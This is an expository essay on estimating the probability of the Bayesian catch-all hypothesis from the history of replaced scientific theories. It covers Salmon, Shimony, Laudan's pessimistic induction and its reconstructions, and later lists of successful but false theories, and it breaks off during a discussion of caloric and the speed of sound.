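# Estimating the probability of a missing hypothesis from the history of replaced theories

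## What the catch-all hypothesis is and what history would have to supply

Scientists, doctors and detectives often list the explanations they can think of, compare each with the evidence and divide their confidence among them. The probabilities they assign should add up to one only if the list is complete, and people seldom know that it is. A hypothesis is listed if someone has stated it and it is under consideration. The catch-all hypothesis is the claim that no listed hypothesis is right. Leaving it out of the sum amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

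Some philosophers of science would estimate the probability of a missing hypothesis from history. Past researchers also worked from lists of hypotheses, and some theories they accepted on good evidence were later replaced by theories nobody had thought of at the time. A count of such cases might show how often competent researchers' lists leave out the truth. Getting from the historical record to that figure takes several steps, most of them disputed.

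### Bayes' rule and the incomplete list

The calculations rest on Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. A hypothesis starts with a prior, the probability it has before one takes the evidence at issue into account, and ends with a posterior, the probability it has afterwards. It also has a likelihood, which is the probability that this evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true. To get the posterior, multiply prior by likelihood, then divide by the sum of the same products for all the hypotheses:

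posterior of H = (prior of H × likelihood on H) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over every hypothesis)

The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon illustrates the rule in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990) with a factory that makes can openers. A new machine makes 5,000 a day, of which 1% are defective, and an old machine makes 1,000, of which 3% are defective. Someone picks one of the day's openers at random and finds it defective. The new machine made 50 of the defective openers and the old one made 30, so the chance that this one came from the new machine is 50 out of 80, or 5/8.

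Suppose the factory has a third machine, missing from its records, that made another 20 defective openers. The right answer drops from 5/8 to 1/2. The odds of the new machine against the old one are still 5 to 3, and nothing in the first calculation would have revealed the mistake.

Most scientific lists are like the faulty books. Salmon's example is the nineteenth-century contest between the particle and wave theories of light. He treats the two as incompatible, but both could be false, so a proper calculation needs a third entry to cover that possibility. Salmon calls this entry the "catchall hypothesis", a name he takes from the 1970 essay *Scientific Inference* by the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) identifies the idea in earlier work by the statistician Leonard Savage.

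Shimony called his position "tempered personalism". Personalists hold that probabilities are a person's own degrees of belief, and that reason requires only that these be consistent with one another. Shimony tempered this by adding the rule that a seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance by the end of the investigation. He restated the rule in *Vindication*, his 1975 reply to the philosopher Paul Teller. He credits the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys with stating it first.

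A hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, since zero times any likelihood is zero. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, gives the example of Einstein's general theory of relativity. If physicists had already assigned all their probability to older theories, they would have had none left for Einstein's, and no observation could have changed that. The catch-all reserves some probability for theories that nobody has stated yet.

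### How much depends on the number

Suppose the only listed hypotheses are two rivals, A and B, and A is four times as probable as B. If the list is complete, A has a probability of 0.8 and B has 0.2. If the catch-all has probability c, A and B share the remaining 1 − c, so A has 0.8 × (1 − c) and B has 0.2 × (1 − c).

| Probability of the catch-all | A | B | Ratio of A to B | A after evidence rules out B |
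|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 to 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 4 to 1 | 0.35 |

A is probably true if the catch-all has a probability of 0.1 and probably false if it has a probability of 0.6, even though A is just as strongly favored over its only stated rival in both cases. Two researchers could therefore agree on every experiment and on the ranking of the theories, and still disagree about whether to believe the top-ranked one.

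The last column covers the case in which new evidence refutes B outright and is equally probable on A and on the catch-all. Much scientific argument takes this form, with researchers ruling out the competitors one by one and accepting whatever is left. Samuel Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, shows that without evidence against the catch-all itself, refuting listed rivals can never raise a theory's probability above its starting probability divided by the sum of that probability and the catch-all's. If there is probably an unlisted theory at least as plausible as the best listed one, the catch-all deserves at least as much probability as the best listed theory, which limits that theory to about one half.

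### Why logic does not fix the number

The axioms of probability constrain very little beyond how a person's probabilities fit together. Romanovskiy points out that someone who is certain a coin will land heads violates none of them. Every row of the table also satisfies the axioms.

Logic completes the list of hypotheses in some everyday cases. If the listed hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, the catch-all is that she is not, and the false-positive rate of her test gives the likelihood of a positive result under the catch-all. Any theory and its denial also form a complete list, but in fundamental science the denial is nearly useless. Ruhmkorff takes the hypothesis that the Earth's rotation completely explains the Sun's apparent motion across the sky. Its denial covers some arrangements of the heavens in which the stars would seem to shift over the year and others in which they would not,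 so no observation of the stars has a clear likelihood under the denial.

The usual ways of choosing a prior do not work here either. Scientists judge a new theory's plausibility partly by virtues such as simplicity and scope. Romanovskiy compares the catch-all to a container of unknown size that holds an unknown number of theories with unknown content. The philosopher Patrick Maher argued in 1995 that people can still have opinions about such theories, for instance that the next one is unlikely to be simpler than any existing one. Romanovskiy grants this but thinks such opinions are not enough to set a prior, because scientists weigh simplicity against scope only once they know what a theory claims. Another suggestion is to infer the prior from the odds at which a person would bet on the catch-all, but a sensible person might decline to bet at any odds.

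### Leaving the number blank

If nothing fixes the number, one can do without it. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed this in 2016 as "open-minded Bayesianism", and Sterkenburg and de Heide set out its main versions. In the "vocal" version, the reasoner represents the catch-all's prior and likelihood with separate symbols that never take numerical values. In the "silent" version, the reasoner drops the symbols and states every probability on the assumption that one of the listed hypotheses is true. In both versions, the reasoner can still compare listed hypotheses by the ratios of their probabilities. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, the vocal reasoner takes its prior out of the catch-all's, which the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off".

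Wenmackers and Romeijn's running example is a food inspector who allows for two kinds of kitchen. Each dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. A careless kitchen would produce that result about once in 3,000 inspections and a careful one once in ten billion, so the result favors a careless kitchen by more than three million to one. Then she realizes that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case five positives were certain. If she had given contamination a prior of only one in a thousand and split the rest evenly between the two kitchens, its posterior would now be about 86%.

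The result was improbable on both of the original hypotheses, which gave the inspector a reason to look for others. Before looking, she could not tell from her calculation how likely she was to find one.

Sterkenburg and de Heide raise two difficulties for the proposal. First, it is unclear what an indefinite probability is. If the catch-all's prior were merely unknown, it would still either be below, say, 0.3 or not, and its value would limit how much probability a new hypothesis could take from it, but an indefinite prior sets no clear limit. Second, they prove that the versions Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed lose ordinary Bayesian reasoning's guarantee that a reasoner whose list contains the truth will almost surely converge on it as evidence accumulates. Convergence can fail when false new hypotheses keep arriving without end, each tailored to fit the data already collected. Sterkenburg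 and de Heide's repair prevents old data from counting in favour of a new hypothesis.

The conditional form of the answer is a more immediate drawback for anyone who has to act. Knowing that A has a probability of 0.8 if the truth is on the list is enough for choosing between A and B. Deciding whether to stake a costly project on A, or to pay for a search for something better, also requires the probability that the truth is on the list, which Wenmackers and Romeijn leave unspecified.

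### What a historical frequency would add

The history of science might supply a probability for the catch-all. Salmon holds that priors are best understood as estimates of how often hypotheses of a certain kind succeed. On that view, the catch-all's prior could be estimated from the share of past lists, drawn up in comparable circumstances, that omitted the true hypothesis. Suppose, for illustration, that a historian examined fifty past contests between theories and found the truth missing from thirty of the lists. The value of 0.6 in the table would then have some support beyond temperament.

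Shimony reasoned loosely from history. According to Salmon, he thought experience had shown science to be difficult and frustrating, so one should give fairly low priors to the stated hypotheses and a fairly high one to the catch-all. But Romanovskiy reports that Shimony advised against giving the catch-all any prior. The two accounts are consistent if "fairly high" was a general judgement that he declined to express as a number.

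When Teller suggested justifying the tempering rule from the long record of human inquiry, Shimony answered that this would take "enormous extrapolations". Natural scientists mostly look for universal laws, which go beyond any finite body of data, so claims about which classes of hypotheses contain near-truths are far from anything observed. The historian with the fifty contests faces the same difficulty, because marking a past list as missing the truth requires knowing the truth. In practice, the historian has to use today's theories in its place.

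Such a frequency might apply to some kinds of theory and not others. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that past scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of serious alternatives to their fundamental theories, and that present scientists are probably in the same position. Romanovskiy accepts that a record of this kind supports a high prior for the catch-all when the theories are about the ultimate nature of matter. He sees no such support when the question is whether syphilis was native to Europe, came from the Americas, or evolved in Europe from an American ancestor. The uncertainty there is real, but smaller and more ordinary.

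Ruhmkorff doubts that the historical record settles the matter even for fundamental theories. He thinks Stanford's cases show that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, but not that alternatives exist now. If a science stayed stable for a long time despite vigorous attempts to find rivals, that might be evidence that the list is complete, but it could take generations to get. Meanwhile, he tentatively defends letting scientists adopt either a relatively high or a relatively low probability for the catch-all. If he is right, history may narrow the range of reasonable values without determining a single one.

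### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

The historical record is largely a record of turnover, the replacement of an accepted theory by one incompatible with it. Arguments from that record, the best known being the pessimistic induction from past failures to doubt about present theories, can slide between three probabilities:

- the chance that an accepted theory is false
- the chance that scientists will replace it by a given date
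- the chance that the truth is unlisted.

An accepted theory can be false while the true one is elsewhere on the list. In the worked example with the catch-all at 0.1, A has a 0.28 chance of being false, made up of a 0.18 chance that B is true and a 0.1 chance that the true theory is unlisted. Astronomy after Galileo's telescopic observations comes close to a real case. Galileo saw Venus go through a wide range of phases, which refuted Ptolemy's system and agreed with that of Copernicus. But nobody could detect the yearly shift in the stars' positions that a moving Earth should produce. Tycho Brahe's system, with a stationary Earth, the Sun circling it and the other planets circling the Sun, fitted both observations. Salmon judges it clearly the best theory available until Newton. An astronomer who followed the evidence would therefore have accepted Tycho's false theory even though Copernicus's,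 which was far closer to the truth, was already on the list.

Whether a theory is replaced by a given date depends on more than whether it is true. A false theory can last a long time if nobody looks in the right place, and scientists can abandon a true one by mistake. Salmon notes that Volta's battery gave physicists a steady electric current in 1800, but Oersted discovered only in 1820 that a current moves a compass needle. Physicists knew that a static charge has no such effect, and the needle responds in an unexpected direction, so for twenty years hardly anyone ran the experiment properly. Someone measuring how long beliefs last would have recorded two decades of stability that were due to this lack of testing. A formula can connect the three probabilities, but only with further estimates, such as how quickly researchers find out that a theory is false and how often its replacement was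 already on the list.

If a single wrong decimal made a theory false, nearly every theory would be false, so the dispute is usually about approximate truth. A theory is approximately true if it is close enough to the truth that its central claims, and the entities it is about, remain after the theory is corrected. Scientific realism is the view that our successful scientific theories are probably approximately true. Success here means empirical success, the degree to which a theory has fit and predicted observations.

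Historians can disagree about what counts as "close enough," and the standard they choose changes how many past lists of theories they count as missing the truth. Ruhmkorff describes the long dispute over whether modern humans evolved in Africa and spread from there or evolved separately in several regions. As genetic data accumulated, the dispute became a competition among intermediate theories, which differ over how much modern humans interbred with archaic populations and where. By a strict standard, neither of the original theories was true, so the truth was missing from the list. A historian with a looser standard could judge one of them mostly right and count the truth as having been on the list.

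## The argument from past failures and its different conclusions

The name "pessimistic induction" covers several arguments that start from much the same record of failed theories but differ in what they claim. Some conclude that current theories are probably false, others only that a theory's success is a poor guide to its truth. Estimating the prior probability of the catch-all hypothesis requires an argument that gives a probability, and fewer versions do so than the name suggests.

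### The "bankruptcy of science"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* recounts that the argument was already a public controversy in Paris in the 1890s. In 1889 the critic Ferdinand Brunetière had asked whether natural selection might soon be forgotten like Descartes's vortices. In 1895 he declared science at least partly bankrupt because it had not changed the face of the world as promised. In an 1893 essay, Tolstoy argued by analogy that, unless the nineteenth century was an exception, some of what its learned men called science would one day be seen as they saw medieval scholasticism, though he did not estimate how much.

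The physiologist Charles Richet answered with a historical counterexample. In 1823 Prevost and Dumas failed to isolate the coloring matter of blood and wrote that almost certainly nobody ever would. Forty years later chemists had isolated hemoglobin and were studying it. Richet and the chemist Marcelin Berthelot also argued that scientists had broken no promise to reveal the essence of things, because they had only ever offered to describe phenomena and find their laws.

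Henri Poincaré, the mathematician and physicist, gave a more ambitious answer at the International Congress of Physics in Paris in 1900. He granted that the public saw "ruins accumulated on ruins", but thought people had misunderstood what theories are for. His main example was Augustin Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light. Fresnel took light to be a vibration in the ether, a medium that supposedly filled space. Maxwell's later theory explained light by electromagnetic fields but reproduced Fresnel's equations. Poincaré inferred that science can discover the relations among things, which equations express, but not what the things are. Two years later, in the introduction to *Science and Hypothesis*, he wrote that theories "do not entirely perish" and that the true reality is in the traces that remain.

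The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann saw a problem with using history to dismiss atoms while trusting equations. If the replacement of past theories is a reason to distrust hypotheses about atoms, it is also a reason to distrust equations, unless the equations have survived. Boltzmann thought that some achievements of physics, not just equations, might last for good.

None of these writers offered a rate of failure, but Poincaré's answer affects any later attempt to find one. A historian will record Fresnel's theory as largely a success if he looks for surviving equations, but as a failure if he looks for surviving posits (the entities and processes that exist according to a theory), because physicists no longer believe in the ether.

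### Hesse, Putnam and Newton-Smith

The argument returned in the 1970s in sharper forms. In *Truth and the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (1976), the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a "principle of no privilege", on which our own theories are as open to radical change as past theories were. She argued that every scientific system includes an account of what the world is made of, and that these accounts have changed radically. If the present has no privilege, we must call all the accounts true or all of them false. They cannot all be true because they conflict, so they are all false.

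The argument depends mostly on the choice between "all true" and "all false". At most one of several conflicting theories can be true, but the latest could be that one. A milder use of Hesse's principle does give an upper limit on each theory's probability. Suppose four incompatible theories have dominated a field in turn, and someone gives them equal probabilities. None can then have a probability above 1/4, since the four probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. But equal probabilities make sense only if none of the evidence collected between the first theory and the fourth favors the fourth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Hesse's premise of conflict needs support from case histories, since two theories may describe the same entities differently.

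In *What Is "Realism"?*, Hilary Putnam (1975) asked when two theories are about the same entities. He began with the no-miracles argument, according to which it would be a miracle if theories of electrons, curved space-time or DNA predicted observations correctly and no such things existed. Their success is to be expected if the things exist and the theories are partly true accounts of them. Putnam then asked what would follow if each generation of scientists discarded the posits of the one before. He thought an induction would eventually become "overwhelmingly compelling": no theoretical term used more than fifty or so years ago referred to anything real, so none used now does either.

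Putnam repeated this passage in a 1978 book, and it is now the standard source for the pessimistic induction, often labelled "disastrous". He saw the induction as a danger that a good theory of reference should avert, and his remedy was to give past scientists the benefit of the doubt. Nothing exactly fits Niels Bohr's early description of the electron, but there are particles with the right charge and mass that cause the effects Bohr was explaining, so Putnam concluded that Bohr was talking about them. He would not extend the same benefit to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off. So he held that some old terms referred and some did not, but he gave no proportion. Even a proportion would have measured only reference, and a theory can be about real things and still be badly wrong about them.

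William Newton-Smith's version of the argument, in his 1981 book *The Rationality of Science*, includes a time limit. He wrote that there is inductive support for the claim that any theory will turn out to be false within "say 200 years" of its proposal. Taken literally, this is a 100% failure rate within 200 years, though "say" marks the number of years as approximate. The claim also does not determine a hazard rate, which is the chance that a theory still standing will be found false in the next year or decade. It could be true whether theories typically last 20 years or 150.

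Newton-Smith was also speaking of strict truth. He accepted that current theories are strictly false, but defended realism by arguing that they are getting nearer the truth, since nothing else would explain why they predict so much better than their predecessors. By that standard, the probability of the catch-all would be close to 1 in every field with a record of replaced theories. This figure would be of little use to a scientist, because it would be the same for slightly inaccurate theories and for theories about substances that do not exist.

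### What Laudan attacked

The most influential version comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. His targets were Putnam and other realists who treated realism as an empirical hypothesis and the success of science as its confirmation. Laudan found two claims behind their no-miracles argument:

- If a theory is approximately true, it will be successful.
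- If a theory is successful, it is probably approximately true.

He objected to the step from truth to success, arguing that nobody had defined approximate truth well enough to justify it. On a definition in the spirit of Karl Popper, a theory is approximately true if it has far more true consequences than false ones. But all of such a theory's consequences tested so far could still be false.

He used history mainly against the step from success to truth, and that part of his argument runs as follows:

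1. A theory is not approximately true if its central posits do not exist. If there were nothing like genes, no theory of genes could be close to the truth.
2. Many past theories were successful although, as far as we can now judge, their central posits do not exist.
3. So success does not justify the belief that a theory is approximately true.

Laudan supported the second premise with a list of a dozen theories, from the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy to the optical ether. His standard for success was fairly relaxed. A theory had to explain a broad range of things and lead to confirmed predictions. Realists could demand more, but Laudan thought a very strict standard would defeat their purpose. They want to explain why science in general works so well, and much of science has not been successful by a strict enough standard.

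He also gave cases in which the things a successful theory posits exist, but the theory is still far from true. Between about 1920 and 1960, geologists had a productive science of mountains, rocks and continents, all of which are real, but most geologists denied that continents move sideways.

In a famous estimate, Laudan "daresay[s]" that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms we now think refer to real things, one could find half a dozen once successful theories whose terms mostly do not. Six failures for each survivor would be a failure rate of 6/7, or about 86%. This is a guess, and Laudan says elsewhere in the paper that a proper test would need an extensive search of the historical record, which he could not carry out there. He also compares "highly successful" survivors with failures that were only "once successful", and if failures can qualify more easily than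 survivors, the ratio will be too high. On the other hand, Samuel Ruhmkorff points out in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* that the estimate covers only failures of reference, so cases like the geologists' would push the ratio of false to true successful theories above six to one.

Laudan argues that realists have not justified the inference from a theory's success to its truth. He says they cannot justify it by pointing out that realism would explain the success of science, because that argument moves from a hypothesis's true consequences to its truth, which is the kind of inference their opponents doubt. The eight conclusions at the end of his paper do not include the claim that current theories are probably false, and he adds that he has not refuted the possibility of a realist account of science.

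### A reductio and a statistical argument

Later writers nonetheless often took Laudan to have argued that current theories are probably false. Juha Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, separates two arguments that people had run together. One is a reductio, which starts by assuming a claim in order to derive a contradiction from it:

1. Assume that success is a reliable test of truth.
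2. Then most of today's successful theories are true.
3. Then most past theories are false, since they differ significantly from today's.
4. But many of those past theories were successful too.
5. So success is not a reliable test of truth.

The truth of today's theories enters the argument only as a consequence of the assumption in step 1, so once that assumption is rejected, nothing follows about whether they are true or false. Saatsi notes that the argument's conclusion would hold even if all of them were likely to be true. Similarly, finding that a thermometer is broken doesn't show that the room is cold. An antirealist, who rejects scientific realism, can be content with this result, because without the no-miracles argument there may be no good reason to believe current theories, and antirealism requires only agnosticism about them.

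Saatsi's other reconstruction is statistical:

1. Of all successful theories, past and present, most are false by current lights.
2. Current theories do not differ from past ones in any observable respect that would help a realist explain their success.
3. Success is not a reliable sign of truth, as the reductio shows, and there is no other reliable sign.
4. So any given current successful theory is probably false.

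This argument does conclude with a probability that a theory is false, but Saatsi warns that predicting the theory's replacement would need a further argument.

The statistical argument has a difficulty that the reductio avoids. Ruhmkorff credits the philosopher Jarrett Leplin with observing that the argument undermines its own premise if it relies on current theories to show that past ones were false, then concludes that current theories are probably false too. A historian can partly avoid this problem, because if a field has gone through four mutually incompatible theories, at least three are false, whether or not the latest is true. But this works only for strict truth, since incompatible theories, such as Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, could both be approximately true.

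Realists are more likely to resist premises 2 and 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that judging all current theories together ignores the evidence for each one, and asks whether anyone would put the theory of bodily humors on a par with modern medicine. Two theories can both count as successful and still have very different records.

Saatsi prefers to read Laudan's argument as the reductio. Wray (2018), in *Four Pessimistic Inductions*, says that Laudan's realist critics reconstructed it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, on Wray's own reading, a single successful but false theory would refute the claim that all successful theories are true. The encyclopedia objects that the long record of failures would then be unnecessary.

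But few realists claim that much. In *The pessimistic induction*, Moti Mizrahi rejects the argument whether it is read as a reductio, a generalization from cases or a set of counterexamples. He says realists hold only that success is a good sign of approximate truth, as flying is characteristic of birds even though kiwis do not fly. (Bats, which fly but are not birds, would be a closer parallel, since the problem cases for realists are successful theories that are false.) To refute the realists' claim, a critic has to show that exceptions are common. How common they would have to be depends partly on how many false theories there were in all, and this leads to the objection that the argument neglects base rates.

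### Four uses of the record

Wray's classification is broader than Saatsi's. In an earlier paper, Wray (2015), in *Pessimistic Inductions*, he distinguishes four varieties by what their authors wanted to establish:

- Putnam's induction about whether theoretical terms refer
- the reductio, with Laudan's attack on the link between truth and success
- arguments that use past failures to learn what science does achieve
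- Kyle Stanford's induction about scientists' failure to conceive of alternatives.

Poincaré's answer and the work of the philosopher Nicholas Rescher both concern what science achieves. Rescher expected scientists to change their ideas about nature radically as they explored new conditions, so he gave up the idea that science converges on a final picture. He still thought knowledge was growing and, according to Wray, saw that growth in the increasing number of scientific specialties.

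Stanford's version is the closest to the catch-all because it concerns the hypotheses that scientists leave off their lists. Someone could use it to estimate a probability by counting the past scientific communities that missed a serious alternative and the comparable ones that did not. Counting only the communities that missed one is not enough, just as a list of plane crashes is not enough to work out the risk of flying. Wray calls for a systematic collection of historical evidence to find out whether it supports a strong induction.

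### "Most" or "a significant fraction"

A stronger conclusion requires a larger share of past failures. Ludwig Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the statistical argument. In the strong form, scientists later refuted most successful theories, perhaps 90%, so they will refute most or all of today's. In the weak form, they later refuted at least a significant fraction, perhaps 20%, so they will refute at least some of today's. The strong form supports disbelief in current theories, while the weak form supports agnosticism, because nobody knows which ones are sound. Tolstoy's prediction fits the weak form, since it was about "some" of the science of his day.

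The weak premise is much easier to support from history, and Fahrbach, himself a realist, holds that even this premise would be enough to refute scientific realism. That doesn't seem to follow if the fraction is near 20%, because a current theory would then have about an 80% chance of escaping refutation, which is consistent with the realist's claim that it is probably approximately true. The weak premise threatens realism only if the actual fraction is much larger than 20%, or if realists need more confidence than "probably".

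Fahrbach also shows what a calculation would involve. Imagine N scientific fields, each with exactly one accepted theory at any time, and let R be the number of successful theories that scientists have refuted so far. There have then been R + N successful theories in all, counting today's, and the refuted share is

R ÷ (R + N)

With 100 fields and an average of three changes in each, the share is 300/400, or 75%. If only a third of the fields have had a change, and only one each, the share is about 25%. Dividing R by N instead gives about 33% in the second case, and Fahrbach finds it unclear which of these two figures to project onto current theories.

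Background assumptions can change the projection further. The changes in a third of the fields may be a sign that theories in the other fields are also unstable but have not been refuted yet, which would be a reason to expect more refutations than the past share suggests. Or theories in the other fields may have stayed the same because scientists there found the truth, and scientists in some of the fields that changed may have found it by now too, which would be a reason to expect fewer. Fahrbach concludes that there is little sense in stating such arguments more precisely than with the words "most" and "some". If he is right, we could at best use the record to distinguish a high prior for the catch-all from a low one.

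### Why the reductio leaves the prior open

Bayes' rule makes the difference between the reductio and the statistical argument plain. Take the reductio at its most damaging, and suppose that success is no evidence of truth at all, so that a false theory is as likely to succeed as a true one. Let p be the probability of a theory before anyone knows whether it succeeds, and L the likelihood of success, the same in either case. After the theory succeeds, its probability is

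(p × L) ÷ (p × L + (1 − p) × L) = p

Two people who start by giving the theory probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 can both accept the reductio in full, and their probabilities will stay the same. If the theory is the only one on the list, they give the catch-all 0.1 and 0.7 respectively. The reductio removes one reason for lowering the catch-all's probability, but it does not determine the starting probability.

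A frequency from the statistical argument could provide a starting point for estimating the probability that the true hypothesis is missing from the list. Laudan's ratio, if the count were sound, would give a current successful theory about an 86% chance of having central posits that do not exist. Fahrbach's illustration of the weak form would give about a 20% chance of refutation. Neither figure is itself the probability that the true hypothesis is missing.

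Using such a frequency as a prior would also answer part of the complaint that the pessimistic induction ignores current evidence, since new evidence could still change a theory's probability. But the frequency comes from theories that were already successful, so it takes the usual confirmed predictions into account. Raising a theory's probability above that figure because it has made such predictions counts the same evidence twice. Only evidence that the failed theories lacked, such as success in much more demanding tests, should raise it.

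Reading Laudan's argument as the reductio is a good defense of it. Even if his ratio were far too high and his list were a poor sample of past theories, he would still have a case against the inference from success to truth, as long as enough of his examples held up. But someone who uses this defense when critics attack the count cannot then cite six to one as the odds against a current theory. Those odds require a defined population of theories, a fair sample from it and some reason to think that today's theories belong with the ones that failed.

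## Checking the lists of successful theories later judged false

Laudan's ratio of six to one was a guess, but he named twelve theories that he considered both successful and false. Other philosophers have since made their own lists. These lists are the closest thing to data behind the pessimistic induction, so it matters which entries belong on them.

The philosopher Timothy Lyons published a list of thirteen theories in 2002. In 2013 Peter Vickers, in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, gathered twenty cases, some from Lyons and some new to the debate. Together, the three lists have 34 different entries.

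| Who lists them | Theories |
|---|---|
| All three | phlogiston; caloric; Fresnel's optical ether |
| Laudan and Lyons | Maxwell's electromagnetic ether |
| Lyons and Vickers | Rankine's vortex theory of heat; Kekulé's benzene molecule; Bohr's atom; Dirac's theory of the positron |
| Laudan only | crystalline spheres; bodily humors; effluvia as the cause of static electricity; catastrophist geology; the vibratory theory of heat; vital forces; circular inertia; spontaneous generation |
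| Lyons only | Newtonian mechanics; Fermat's principle of least time; Dalton's atoms; Mendeleev's periodic law; the early Big Bang theory |
| Vickers only | embryos directed by a vital force; Weismann's theory of inheritance; the Titius-Bode law; Kepler on the Sun's rotation; Kirchhoff's theory of diffraction; Sommerfeld's fine structure; Velikovsky on Venus; steady-state cosmology; the achromatic telescope; Minkowski on the momentum of light; S-matrix theory; Lorentz on the electron's mass; the thermodynamic limit |

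Vickers left out six of Lyons's theories because they seemed to him less significant for the debate. It is easy to see why for some of them, such as Dalton's and Mendeleev's, since the atoms and elements at the base of those theories exist.

The people who compiled these lists were looking for counterexamples. Lyons (2015), in *Scientific Realism*, uses them to refute the claim that successful theories are approximately true. This argument doesn't depend on the number of counterexamples, and it gives no one a reason to record the successful theories that have not been judged false. Estimating a failure rate requires counting those theories too, and being stricter about which theories count as failures.

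### Three tests for an entry

To count as a failure when estimating how often accepted theories fail, an entry should pass three tests:

- Scientists in the field accepted the theory.
- The theory was successful, in a sense that the historian has stated.
- Scientists now think its central claims are false.

Some of the theories on Vickers's list never gained acceptance. In 1950 Immanuel Velikovsky, drawing on myths and ancient manuscripts, claimed that Jupiter had ejected Venus, which then nearly collided with the Earth a few thousand years ago. He concluded that Venus must still be hot. He was right about the heat, and most scientists at the time expected Venus to be cold, but astronomers never accepted his theory. Vickers includes the case to show that a surprising correct prediction isn't always impressive, since any surface temperature above about 50°C would have counted as hot.

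Steady-state cosmology, which held that the universe has always looked much as it does now, is a more borderline case. It had eminent supporters in the 1950s and 1960s, but the contest between it and the Big Bang theory was still undecided. Vickers notes that people often credit its supporters with predicting quasars and the abundance of helium in the universe (about 25%). However, George Gamow, one of the scientists he names for the helium prediction, was a leading advocate of the Big Bang.

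Other entries contain no explanation that scientists once believed and later judged false. The Titius-Bode law is a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun. It predicted the distance of Uranus to within 2% before astronomers discovered the planet, but it doesn't explain why the planets are where they are. The "thermodynamic limit" is the assumption that a substance contains infinitely many particles, which physicists make when calculating how it melts or boils but have never believed. The vibratory theory of heat, which is on Laudan's list, is a doubtful entry for a different reason. In some versions heat was a vibration of the ether, but in others it was a motion of the particles of matter, which is close to the modern view.

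### Raising the standard of success

Most of the argument has been about what counts as success. Realists responded to Laudan's relaxed standard by asking for novel predictions, and in 1985 the philosopher Alan Musgrave wrote that few of Laudan's theories, and arguably none, had made any. Vickers (2016), in *Towards a realistic success-to-truth inference for scientific realism*, reports that philosophers have gradually come to accept that the theories of phlogiston, caloric and the nineteenth-century ethers did. For example, Joseph Priestley used the phlogiston theory to predict that heating a calx (a metal oxide) in "inflammable air" (hydrogen) would turn it into metal, and it did.

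Some realists also require that the theory belong to a mature science. According to *The Machine Scientists*, the philosopher John Worrall concedes that Fresnel's optics meets both requirements, and the realist Stathis Psillos says the caloric theory of heat does too.

| Standard of success | Entries on Laudan's list that meet it |
|---|---|
| Fitted a range of facts and led to some confirmed predictions | 12 |
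| Made novel predictions | 4 (phlogiston, caloric and the two ethers) |
| Made novel predictions in a mature science | 2 (caloric and Fresnel's ether) |

The drop from twelve failed theories to two does not by itself support realism, because it does not show that the failure rate fell. The stricter standard also removes many theories that scientists still accept, and nobody has counted those. If it removes the same proportion of accepted theories as of failed ones, the failure rate stays the same.

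Looking for novel predictions has also turned up failed theories that Laudan missed. In *Realism on the rocks*, Rossetter (2018) describes James Hutton, an eighteenth-century geologist who believed that God had designed the Earth to stay habitable. Since erosion carries soil into the sea, Hutton reasoned, the Earth must have some way of making new land, and he proposed that underground heat did it. He predicted that where granite met layered rock, veins of granite would run into the layers, and pieces of layered rock would be stuck in the granite, but no pieces of granite would be stuck in the layered rock. In 1785 he found this at Glen Tilt in Scotland.

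A prediction may be called "novel" because nobody yet knew the result, or because the theorist did not use the result in building the theory. Lyons adopts the second, looser meaning, and this choice affects which cases count. Kyle Stanford objects more generally that realists have no principled way to say how much success is enough. Vickers answers that confidence should rise by degrees as predictions become more precise and less likely to come true by luck. This is sensible for judging a single theory, but a historian counting theories still has to choose a cutoff for success.

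### The crystalline spheres

Many ancient and medieval astronomers believed that nested transparent spheres carried the planets around the Earth. Astronomers could predict the planets' positions fairly well using Ptolemy's geometry, in which a planet moves on a small circle whose center moves around a larger one. The calculation requires the sizes and speeds of the circles, and its results are the same whatever carries the planets.

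The spheres did contribute to another calculation. Ptolemy assumed that they fitted together without gaps and used this to work out the distance to each one. He put the stars about 20,000 Earth radii away, which is less than the real distance to the Sun. In 1577 Tycho Brahe's measurements put a comet well beyond the Moon, where solid spheres should have blocked its path.

Later astronomers abandoned the spheres entirely but kept the planets' periods, and they could explain much of the geometry because some of Ptolemy's circles reproduce the effect of the Earth's own motion. The theory of the spheres meets the tests of acceptance and falsity, but its success came from the geometry. It also wasn't a complete failure of imagination, since the Stoics had already suggested that the planets move freely through a fluid.

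### Caloric and the speed of sound

In the late eighteenth century, many chemists and physicists thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, which flowed from hot bodies into cold ones. Laudan points out that they used it to explain the conduction and radiation of heat and its role in chemical reactions. (He includes Count Rumford among them, although Rumford is best known for his experiments against caloric.)

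The theory's most famous quantitative success concerns sound. Newton had calculated the speed of sound in air from the air's pressure P and density ρ:

speed = √(P ÷ ρ)

This gives about 280 meters per second at the freezing point of water, but the measured speed is about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace found the mistake. A sound wave squeezes air so quickly that the heat has no time to escape. The squeezed air warms up and pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster. Laplace's corrected formula is

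speed = √(γ × P ÷ ρ)

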